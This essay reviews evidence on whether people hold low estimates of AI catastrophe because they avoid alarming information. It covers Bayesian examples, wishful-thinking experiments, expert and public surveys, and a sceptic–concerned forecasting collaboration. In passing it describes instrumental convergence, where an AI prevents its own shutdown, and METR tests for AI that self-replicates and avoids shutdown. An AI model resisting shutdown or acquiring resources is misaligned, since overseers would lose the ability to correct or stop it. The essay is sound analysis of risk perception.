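When people avoid learning whether they have a disease, their errors cancel out across the group, but this doesn't happen with a shared danger. If 1,000 people each have a 20% risk of an illness and refuse the test, about 200 of them are ill, so their 20% estimates are right on average. But everyone lives in the same world, so people who stay at 20% for AI risk are all too low if AI is dangerous and all too high if it is safe. Their estimates are right on average only across the possibilities they cannot yet rule out.

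Researchers could also use the rule to check someone's estimate without knowing the true risk. They could ask a person who has not read the arguments what their estimate would probably be after reading them. Someone who says 20% now and 35% after reading is being inconsistent, unless they expect to be persuaded by something other than good evidence, such as skilful writing. The same is true of a worried person who expects the sceptics' arguments to calm them.

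Even stopping at the first good news does not bias a careful reader. Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 20%, reads a report, stops if it is reassuring, and reads a second independent one if it is alarming. There is a 68% chance that the first report is reassuring and they stop at 5.9%. Otherwise their estimate rises to 50%, and the second report is equally likely to raise it to 80% or return it to 20%. The average final estimate is still 20%. About two-thirds of such readers end up less worried than they started, so low estimates among most people are not in themselves a sign of bias. But this holds only if readers give every report they read its full weight.

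### How an estimate becomes too low

Selective avoidance means taking in reassuring evidence while skipping or discounting alarming evidence. If a person with a 20% risk estimate would accept a reassuring report but ignore an alarming one, their estimate either drops to 5.9% or stays at 20%, depending on which report they get. It averages about 10%, half of what it should be. Ignoring only reassuring reports makes the estimate too high.

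| Reader | Average estimate in a dangerous world | Average estimate in a safe world | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every report its full weight | 41% | 15% | 20% |
| Reads nothing | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Ignores alarming reports | 17% | 9% | 10% |
| Ignores reassuring reports | 44% | 26% | 30% |

A reader can also discount bad news without ignoring it. An alarming report should multiply the odds of danger by 4, because it is four times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one. If a reader only doubles the odds, their estimate rises from 20% to 33% instead of 50%, and their average estimate is about 15%.

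The error grows as people read more. Suppose the world is dangerous and someone reads ten independent reports, eight alarming and two reassuring. A reader who counts all ten ends up 99.9% sure that the world is dangerous. A reader who counts only the reassuring reports ends up at 1.5%, more confident that the world is safe than when they started. Similarly, a worried person in a safe world who counts only the two alarming reports out of ten reaches 80%.

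Someone who skips alarming articles must recognise them by something, such as the headline or the author. But a headline can be evidence too. If alarming headlines are more common in a dangerous world, a careful person who sees one should become somewhat more worried, even without reading the article. Skipping the article biases their estimate only if they don't adjust it for the headline.

### Do people learn less from bad news?

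*The Good News-Bad News Effect* (Eil and Rao, 2011) reports an experiment in which participants received feedback on their intelligence or looks. After good news, they revised their estimates roughly as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, requires. After bad news, their revisions were much less predictable and did not reflect the strength of the evidence. In a neutral control condition, it made no difference whether the news was good or bad, so people seem to mishandle bad news mainly when they care about the answer.

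Kozakiewicz also used an IQ test. Some participants received a real but unreliable signal about their rank, and others reported what they would believe after a hypothetical one. She found a substantial asymmetry between responses to good and bad news among those who received a real signal. Comparing the two groups helps separate the effect of good or bad news itself from other errors people make with probabilities.

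In *Motivated Beliefs in Higher Education*, 10% of students in an introductory economics class were willing to pay not to learn their rank on a midterm exam. After students learned their rank, they thought they were less likely to be in the top half of the class and needed more hours of study to get the grade they wanted. If their beliefs had been accurate on average, learning their rank should not have changed them in a predictable direction, so the students had probably been overrating themselves. But this effect was measured in students who found out their rank, so it does not show that those who most wanted to avoid it were the most overconfident.

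These studies concern people's abilities, while *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (Sharot, Korn and Dolan, 2011) examines how people learn about dangers. Nineteen participants in a brain scanner estimated their chance of experiencing each of 80 bad events, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, the researchers showed them the average probability for people like them. Participants later estimated all 80 again.

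When the average was lower than their own estimate, participants moved about 0.72 of a point towards it for each point of difference. When it was higher, they moved only about 0.33 of a point. All 19 participants responded more strongly to the good news by this measure. They remembered the good and bad figures equally well, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference. The same researchers found the pattern in two further behavioural studies. In half of the trials, they asked for the chance that an event would not happen, so a preference for lower numbers doesn't explain it either.

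The main weakness is that the figures described the average person, and participants may have had good reasons to think that they differed from the average. Suppose a non-smoker believes that the average risk of lung cancer is 10% and that their own is 2%. They then learn that the average is 6%. This is good news, because the average risk is lower than they thought. But the researchers would count it as bad news, because 6% is higher than 2%. If the non-smoker then lowered their estimate of their own risk, the researchers would treat a sensible response as a failure to learn.

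Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, report that critics think ordinary Bayesian updating could explain results like these. Engelmann and colleagues also point out that Sharot and her co-workers did not experimentally vary people's reasons for wanting to believe something.

Results from other experiments are mixed. In *Belief updating*, Barron (2021) found no difference in how people respond to good and bad news when only money is at stake. Coutts found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, according to Engelmann and colleagues. Guy Mayraz, whose model of wishful thinking Oster and colleagues used, found evidence of wishful thinking in a 2011 experiment. Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez could not replicate this and found a tendency to pessimism instead. The early evidence was strongest for news about people's own abilities, but follow-up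 studies there have also had mixed results.

A meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl found that people tend to predict the outcomes they want, but it found no such bias when people stated how confident they were or gave a probability. A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability, so this result weakens the case that wishful thinking lowers it.

### Wishful thinking about threats

Engelmann and colleagues noticed that laboratory studies of wishful thinking had mostly offered people prizes, while studies outside the laboratory had mostly looked at people facing dangers such as disease. They thought anxiety might explain why the laboratory results were weaker. In their experiments, participants had to identify which of two patterns had appeared on a screen. One pattern meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock, or of losing money, within eight seconds. The participants' answers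 could not affect this, so their best strategy was to answer as accurately as possible.

| Experiment | Participants | Threat | Drop in accuracy when the pattern was the threatening one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tilted pattern, shown briefly | 60 | Electric shock | 4.1 points |
| 2. Tilted pattern, shown briefly | 221 | Losing money | 16.5 points |
| 3. Eight tilted patterns in a row | 426 | Losing money | 4.3 points |
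| 4. Mostly red or mostly blue dots | 407 | Losing money | 8.5 points |

On average, participants were right 78% of the time when the pattern was harmless and 70% when it was threatening. Because the researchers kept changing which pattern was threatening, a general tendency to choose left or right cannot explain the difference. In a fifth experiment with 600 people, the same bias appeared when the researchers described the money as a possible loss. When they described it as a possible gain, people were pessimistic instead.

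The first experiment also tested the rule about average beliefs. Half of the patterns were threatening, so participants' average belief that they had seen a threatening one should have been 50%, but it was 48.6%. This gap is statistically clear but much smaller than the fall from 20% to 10% in the example above.

Engelmann and colleagues adapted the optimal expectations model to predict when people would deceive themselves most. If the threatening pattern appears and the honest belief that it did is p, the model predicts that a person will instead believe

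p − σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here q is the chance of a shock after the threatening pattern, Z is how bad the shock would be, and σ is how much the person minds waiting for it. M is the prize for accuracy. λ is how hard it is for the person to fool themselves, and it rises as the evidence becomes clearer.

All four experiments supported the prediction about clarity. In the first, wishful thinking lowered accuracy by about 8 points for the hardest patterns but only about 2.5 points for the easier ones. The other predictions had less support. Offering up to 200 times as much for a correct answer did not reduce wishful thinking in the first three experiments. In the fourth, participants could take their time and count the dots, and higher prizes reduced wishful thinking among those who responded by working harder. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious but had no clear effect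 on their wishful thinking.

So people did not seem to weigh comfort against accuracy, although the optimal expectations model assumes that they do. Mayraz's formula fits some of these results better. In that formula, dividing the odds of a bad outcome by 2 lowers a belief of 50% to 33% but lowers a belief of 90% only to 82%. The bias is therefore larger when the evidence is unclear, and it does not depend on the prize for accuracy.

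Arguments about an AI catastrophe are much less clear than a pattern on a screen, and most people would gain little from an accurate estimate. The experiments therefore suggest that wishful thinking about AI is possible and that giving people a reason to be accurate may not be enough to prevent it. But the participants were waiting for a shock that might arrive within seconds. Someone thinking about a possible catastrophe decades away may feel much less anxious and so have less reason to deceive themselves.

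Most participants showed some wishful thinking, but some were more accurate when the pattern was threatening. In the second, third and fourth experiments, a person's bias in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their bias in the other half, so these differences were not just noise. An average tendency towards optimism would not show that any particular sceptic is too optimistic, and some worried people may be biased towards pessimism.

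### Evidence that people never see

Even someone who isn't afraid can have a biased estimate if their sources leave out some of the evidence. Suppose a newspaper covers the report in the example only when it is reassuring. A reader who knows this should treat silence as bad news and raise their estimate to 50%. A reader who draws no conclusion from the silence stays at 20%, and drops to 5.9% when the newspaper does cover the report. Their average estimate is therefore about 10%, the same as that of someone who ignores alarming reports on purpose. If the newspaper covered only alarming reports, this reader's average would be about 30%.

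To illustrate how people might choose such a source, Castagnetti and Schmacker (2022) imagine a student choosing between two supervisors who both praise good work. When the work is poor, one usually tells the student and the other says nothing. A student who picks the second supervisor and forgets that silence means poor work will overrate their own work.

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people make this mistake. Students at the University of Bonn estimated the average of six numbers that a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They first saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them more of the numbers, but favoured those that agreed with their guess. Before starting, they had to correctly answer questions about how this worked.

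In one round, a participant who first saw 150 and guessed high would then see 110, 150 and 110. These four numbers average 130. But the computer always showed every remaining number above 100, so the two missing numbers had to be below 100, with an expected value of 70 each. Including them lowers the average to 110, which was also the true average in this round. Participants who saw the missing numbers rounded to 70 estimated 109.8 on average, while those who had to work out what was missing estimated 119.4.

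Over all the rounds, participants' average error was about half what it would have been if they had ignored the missing numbers completely, but many people corrected either fully or not at all. Telling participants the right answers after each round did not help. An on-screen reminder to think about the numbers they had not seen roughly halved the error, which suggests that many people had not thought of them. People also ignored the missing numbers more often when the arithmetic was harder, even when working out what was missing was just as easy.

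The participants had no reason to want a high or low answer, so this mistake does not require an emotional motive. It also does not favour optimism, since final answers tended to be too high when the first guess was high and too low when it was low. Reading sources that agree with them could likewise make a sceptical person too sceptical about a risk, or a worried person too worried.

People make a similar mistake when they learn from each other. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) had participants play an investment game where they could learn from others' outcomes, and found strong evidence that people neglect how those outcomes were selected. The bias was worse when the other players were more sophisticated. This makes sense if sophisticated investors avoid bad projects, because the outcomes others see are then better than those of a typical project.

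This mistake was easier to correct in Enke's experiment than it is in real life, because participants knew exactly what the computer would hide. A newspaper reader usually does not know which reports the editors rejected or why, so even a reader who remembers that evidence is missing can only guess how much to adjust.

### Avoidance by people who already expect bad news

Some people avoid information because they think the danger is likely. Kőszegi's patient who is too afraid to show a doctor the lump in her breast might give a higher estimate of her risk than a woman who goes for a routine check-up.

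Eil and Rao's participants who turned down their full results after a disappointing hint also had reason to expect bad news. Many investors who avoid checking their accounts after the market falls have reason to expect it too.

Suppose everyone in the example reads the first report. People who find it reassuring then read a second one, but people who find it alarming cannot face any more. The avoiders all estimate their risk at 50%, and half of them are in danger, so they are right on average. The others average 5.9%, and they are also right on average. A researcher comparing the two groups would find the avoiders much more worried, although neither group is biased.

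Fear also keeps some people from getting their HIV results. Golman and colleagues describe a survey by Sullivan, Lansky and Drake of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had been tested, 18% did not return for the result, and 23% of these said they stayed away because they were afraid of it. People who give this reason presumably think there is a real chance they are infected. But they are only about 4% of everyone tested, and the others who did not return may have had ordinary reasons such as lack of time.

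Whether people avoid news also depends on how bad it would be, not just how likely it is. Ganguly and Tasoff offered people tests for two types of herpes, both incurable. Golman and colleagues report that 5% of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had the first type, and 16% did so for the second, which most people thought was more serious. Someone could refuse the second test because they dread the disease more, and still accurately estimate their chance of having it.

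Fear does not consistently lead people to avoid information. Feeling threatened had no average correlation with avoidance in the medical studies that Offer and colleagues pooled. But if fear sometimes has this effect for AI, some people who refuse to read about a possible catastrophe may have high estimates of the risk. They may already find the danger plausible and not want to worry about it, especially if they think they can't prevent it. Others may refuse because they think the idea is absurd or because they have no time. To tell these groups apart, researchers would need to ask people for their estimates, and what they expect to find, before offering them anything to read.

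## Do people avoid arguments that AI could be catastrophic?

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, read a draft of *Human Compatible* by Stuart Russell, another leading AI researcher, before it came out in 2019. The book warns that humanity could be in danger if it loses control of AI systems more capable than people. Bengio understood the argument but carried on with his research. By 2023 he was warning about the danger himself. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that before then he had continued to feel good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to misuse and catastrophe.

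His explanation is partly about self-image. Accepting the danger meant questioning the value of his own work, and he thinks most people want to see themselves as good and useful. It is painful for people to think they may have helped build something destructive, so they push the thought aside or look for reassuring arguments. Even after he changed his mind, he wished on some days that he could stop thinking about the danger.

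But he also had an ordinary reason not to worry. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and that society would benefit greatly from AI long before then. The systems in his laboratory were so much less capable than people that he found it hard to feel threatened by them.

Believing that human-level AI is unlikely to arrive soon can by itself greatly lower someone's estimate of catastrophe. Suppose someone thinks that human-level AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrived. If they think it has a 20% chance of arriving in the next 20 years, their estimate for that period is about 2%. If they raise the 20% to 90%, their estimate becomes 9%, even though they think the technology is no more dangerous than before.

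Bengio's view of when human-level AI would arrive did change sharply. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he first looked for its mistakes, but within a month or two it had impressed him. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning. He came to think, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

His case does not meet Golman and colleagues' definition of information avoidance, because he read the book. He was more like an investor who knows about a loss but would rather not think about it. He describes paying little attention to an argument he already knew, and also believing that the danger was far off, a belief he says was common among AI researchers. His account does not show how much each contributed, and the two may be connected, since someone who would rather not worry may find it easier to believe that a danger is far off.

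Bengio was also describing his motives years later, and people who have changed their minds may be too quick to blame their old view on bias. Someone who had stopped worrying about AI could say, for example, that they had worried because it felt good to be one of the few who saw the danger. Bengio asks people on both sides, including himself, to examine the emotions behind their certainty. He considers it as closed-minded to be certain of doom as to ridicule the danger as science fiction.

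### Denial as an explanation

The group PauseAI campaigns to pause the development of the most powerful AI systems. In *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, it writes that most people first respond to the idea of extinction from AI with ridicule, denial and disbelief, and often become afraid only after thinking about it for a long time. It argues that people cope with bad news about their own death by denying it or by keeping it separate from the rest of their thinking. It adds that AI researchers find the danger even harder to accept, because they would have to admit that their own work is dangerous. PauseAI quotes an interview in which Bengio said, "I didn't want to think too much about it," and guessed that the same was true of others.

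PauseAI assumes the danger is real and then explains why people reject it. But people would also reject an imaginary danger, so rejection alone is not evidence of denial. PauseAI suggests people dismiss the warnings as company hype or cult beliefs because these explanations are comforting, but a comforting explanation can still be true. Worried people can have similar motives. Someone whose job, friendships or reputation depend on the danger being real has a reason to avoid reassuring arguments, and a sceptic could call that denial too.

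Several of the obstacles that PauseAI lists do not involve avoiding information. The arguments are technical and take time to understand. Every past prediction of the end of the world has failed, which gives listeners some reason for doubt. People also fear for their reputations. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune, who said it had been "almost dangerous from a career perspective" to admit being worried. A researcher in that position might give a low estimate in public and a higher one in private, without having avoided the arguments.

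To support the claim, researchers would need to show that some people decline to read the arguments because they expect to be upset, and that this avoidance has lowered their estimates of AI risk.

### Experts who do not know the terms

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines whether sceptical experts know the ideas behind warnings of AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and 111 responded. He asked them how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning.

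One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent agents tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals are. For example, an AI that runs a factory cannot keep running it if someone switches the AI off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe rely on this idea.

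| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals lead to the same subgoals | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
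| Machine learning algorithms | Methods by which computers learn from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A standard way to predict yes-or-no outcomes | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way to model how many variables depend on each other | 41% |

In Field's results, 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard of it. Well over 21% had therefore heard the term, though Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had.

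Experts may not know a term because they specialise in other areas, and they cannot be avoiding an idea they have never heard of. More than 40% of these experts barely knew what empirical risk minimisation was, and fear is an unlikely explanation for that. Experts can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although most hardly knew the term "instrumental convergence".

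Experts who knew the term "instrumental convergence" better were slightly less likely to agree that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. For the alignment problem, the most widely known of the four safety terms, the correlation was −0.10. Knowing about instrumental convergence was almost unrelated to whether experts thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (0.09). These correlations are too weak to support Field's description of the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong, or his suggestion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

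A few people may also have produced much of the correlation. Ten respondents were AI safety researchers, who work with these terms and mostly chose their jobs because they take the danger seriously. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics. If they also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else did, and ratings varied by a typical amount, the gap between these ten people and the rest would by itself produce a correlation of about −0.19.

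Even a strong correlation would not show that learning the ideas makes people worried, because worried people are more likely to read about the danger. Concern and reading can each increase the other. Bengio started reading more about AI safety after his concern had begun to grow, and the reading increased his concern by convincing him that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

By the same reasoning, a sceptic could use Field's data to argue that people worry about AI because they know too little about machine learning. Experts who knew more about Markov random fields were more likely to agree that AGI, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about (a correlation of 0.28). But this argument is no better supported than the claim that sceptics know too little about AI safety.

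42% of the experts agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Bengio used to give a similar reason. This belief may be wrong, but people can hold it without avoiding the arguments.

### Who drops out of surveys

If people dislike thinking about an AI catastrophe, some should stop answering a survey when the subject comes up. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, a research group that regularly surveys AI researchers about the future of the technology, provides figures that help to check this. In 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 took part.

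The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so most people who ignored it can't have been avoiding questions about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and nearly all of them answered the questions about extinction or similarly bad outcomes. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

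These figures are evidence against a strong aversion to the subject, at least among people willing to start the survey. But entering a probability takes only seconds and does not expose anyone to an alarming argument, so someone could answer 5% and still refuse to read a book about the danger. AI Impacts was defending its own survey against criticism, although the drop-out figures are simple counts.

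Some people refuse to take part in AI Impacts' survey because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts invited those who declined to explain why. Only 12 people out of tens of thousands did, and two of them said they wanted to keep such research from helping people who want to slow AI down, or from drawing attention away from existing problems. They were objecting to the survey rather than avoiding bad news. Other people are unusually keen to take part, and a few wrote to check that colleagues interested in AI safety had received an invitation.

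AI Impacts also asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than people. Those who had thought about it little or very little gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, the same as the median for all respondents. People who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. If inattention greatly lowered estimates, those who had thought little about the subject should have given clearly lower ones.

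But people tend to answer in round numbers, so two groups can have the same median even if their estimates differ moderately. People can also think about a subject for years without reading the best arguments on either side. And estimates can depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. AI Impacts mentions a study by Karger and co-workers in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the same form. Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than estimates given in the usual way. So someone may give a low estimate because of how the question was asked, without having avoided any arguments.

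More people dropped out of Field's much smaller survey. Only 87 of the 111 participants reached the final third, which came after a short reading passage. Some of the 24 who left may have disliked the subject. But Field gave some participants an ordinary news article that did not mention AGI or extinction, and many people abandon surveys that ask them to read. To tell whether the subject put people off, we would need to know how many left after each passage.

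### Which warnings move the public

Most Americans do not dismiss the danger. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a "moderate risk" that AI would lead to human extinction, including 20% who saw a "significant risk" and 17% who thought extinction was "almost certain". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covered the same poll that September. These answers are not probabilities, and two people who both put the risk at 5% might describe it differently. Still, anyone who argues that most people are in denial has to explain these answers.

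Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction fail to mobilise the public. The two lead authors work at the Seismic Foundation, and they wanted to find messages that will lead people to demand stronger AI policies. One explanation they give is that reminders of death make people anxious, so people dismiss the message and cling to what they already believe. They also suggest that people underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience they can relate to the danger. These last two explanations concern how well people understand the warning, not whether they want to avoid it.

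In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans messages on six themes, with three messages per theme: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four of the 18 messages and chose the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

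This method compares messages with each other, so someone who found all 18 persuasive would still have to pick the least compelling in every round. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition, and someone can believe in a danger without thinking a petition would help. Most importantly, participants could not decline to read the warnings, so the test measured how persuasive the warnings were, not whether people would avoid them.

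Some of the findings count against the theory that thoughts of death put people off. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, although both concern mass death. The messages about children did well, and people in the focus groups kept mentioning teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, changed public opinion. They attribute this to many viewers having lived through the Second World War. That may be right, but it suggests that people's reactions depend on whether they can picture the danger. The researchers admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that their psychological explanations apply to AI.

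In an earlier survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. But about 60% of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI. People can worry about a risk and still care more about other problems, so a lack of public action does not show that they have avoided the arguments.

### Avoiding the news

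Many people avoid the news in general. According to Clear Europe's account of the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 42% of people often or sometimes do so. The overview describes growing unease among audiences about political, economic and technological turbulence.

For *The Evolving News Landscape* (2026), the Media Insight Project surveyed 1,092 adults and 1,009 teenagers in the United States in February 2026. Of Americans aged 13 or over, 54% said they often or sometimes tried to avoid news in general. About a third found the news very stressful, and only one in ten said it gave them a hopeful view of the world. The survey did not ask about AI news, but people who feel this way might well skip a frightening article about AI.

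A high figure for AI would be hard to interpret, as the answers to other questions show. Americans were most likely to avoid news about celebrities (71%), followed by Donald Trump (62%) and national politics (57%). Few people avoid celebrity news because they are afraid of what they might learn. People are more likely to find it dull or annoying, and some probably feel the same about articles on AI and extinction. A useful survey would also have to ask people why they avoid a subject.

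### Choosing whether to look

Most people can picture losing their job to AI more easily than extinction, so job loss might be a better subject for studying avoidance. The Phoenix Center, an American policy institute, cites a Pew survey in which about three in four employed adults expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general, but only about a third expected a major impact on their own work. The gap could be wishful thinking, but the Phoenix Center warns that calling it optimism bias requires knowing the workers' true risk, which nobody has yet observed. The two answers are also compatible, because a major change to the work of a third of employees would be a major impact on workers in general.

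In a July 2026 press release, the Phoenix Center said that the gap probably reflects workers' inexperience with AI and is unlikely to last. Its chief economist, George Ford, said that people who had used AI at work were "talking themselves into" the risk. But people whose jobs AI can partly do are also more likely to use it at work, so users' greater concern may come from their jobs and not from what they learned by using AI.

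Experiments can deal with this problem by randomly assigning who gets the information. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain a video about AI's benefits for productivity, its potential to replace workers, or neither. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a study presented in April 2026, corrects people's beliefs about the risk automation poses to their own jobs, then examines how this affects their anxiety and support for public policies. Its summary does not mention an option to decline the information.

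Assigning information at random is a good way to measure its effects on people, but it cannot show who would have refused it. The managers who would rather not have known about job losses watched the same video as those who were curious. To study avoidance, researchers have to offer information that people can turn down.

Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo (2025) ran an experiment of this kind on a different subject. Participants chose whether to learn a free and useful fact that affected their own payments. The researchers studied whether one person's avoidance affects another's when ignorance harms everyone's prospects. In their model, ignorance can be contagious, because people have more to dread from finding out if others' failure to look makes the future worse. It can also be self-limiting, if people become more willing to look when others do not.

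An AI catastrophe would be a shared danger. If ignorance of shared dangers is contagious, a researcher at an AI company whose colleagues ignore the risk might be less willing to look into it. This is only an inference from a model that was not designed for AI.

A brief search found no experiment that let people choose whether to see arguments about an AI catastrophe, though one may exist. Such an experiment would need short arguments, including reassuring ones. If people turned down alarming and reassuring arguments equally often, they would probably be uninterested in the subject rather than afraid of bad news.

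## Do low AI risk estimates rise when sceptics study the arguments?

If people give low estimates of AI catastrophe because they have not studied the arguments, their estimates should rise when they do, unless they find the arguments weak. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Their sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the group's median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

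### The 2022 tournament

The project followed up on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants forecast the risks from dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and had an incentive to write arguments that would persuade the others. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a top record in scored forecasting tournaments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

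Some readers thought the participants had not engaged enough with the arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander, who put the chance of extinction from AI at about 33%, suspected in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before. He also suspected that a couple of months, split between AI and a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Another critic, who had taken part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Other readers instead suspected that the experts had spent too much time with people who shared their views and too little with thoughtful sceptics.

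### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues designed their follow-up partly to test these criticisms. In April and May 2023 they ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved them.

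The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI could make this the most important century in history, along with other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Most also attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Both groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and tried to find questions whose answers would change their estimates. The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The concerned group worked a median of 31 hours, far less than the sceptics, who had more to read and chose to spend longer on their forecasts.

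Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered only extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which AI took control but billions of people lived on would not count.

| Group | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, start | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0.0000001–3% |
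| Sceptics, end | 0.46% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned, start | 28.4% | 25% | 4–65% |
| Concerned, end | 23.8% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group changed its estimates. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell. Five of them raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typing error. So 80 hours of study did not consistently raise or lower the sceptics' estimates.

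Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, mostly for reasons other than the sceptics' arguments. Three said that politicians and the public were starting to take the danger more seriously, as GPT-4 had just come out. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Another participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose. A fifth had come to think it more likely that AI would take over without causing a catastrophe as the study defined it, and the sixth gave no reason. The study had no comparison group that only followed the news, so it can't separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of events.

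At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants gave roughly the same sceptical arguments as the sceptics themselves: many things would have to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The sceptics could explain the concerned side's arguments that AI had improved faster than expected, that nobody knew how to align it, and that competition might make developers careless. They also mentioned instrumental convergence, which most of Field's experts barely knew.

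Rosenberg and colleagues themselves judged how well the summaries matched. A stricter test would have had outsiders guess which side wrote each one. Some participants still thought the other group had misunderstood them, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach. They call their findings moderate evidence that poor engagement did not cause the disagreement.

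### Why they still disagreed

The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI is likely to arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The two sides also did not disagree mainly about the next few years. The participants and researchers suggested about 250 questions that could explain the disagreement, most of which would have an answer by 2030. The most useful was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself without help, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A typical pair of opponents gave estimates 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would be expected to narrow that gap by only about one point.

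Most of this small effect comes from the possibility that METR doesn't find these abilities, in which case the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to about 23%. If METR did find them, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. This tenfold rise would barely change a gap measured in percentage points, and the median sceptic saw only a 1% chance that METR would find the abilities. So these sceptics were willing to raise their estimates, but wanted to see the abilities demonstrated first.

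The groups came closer together when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes severe harm in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

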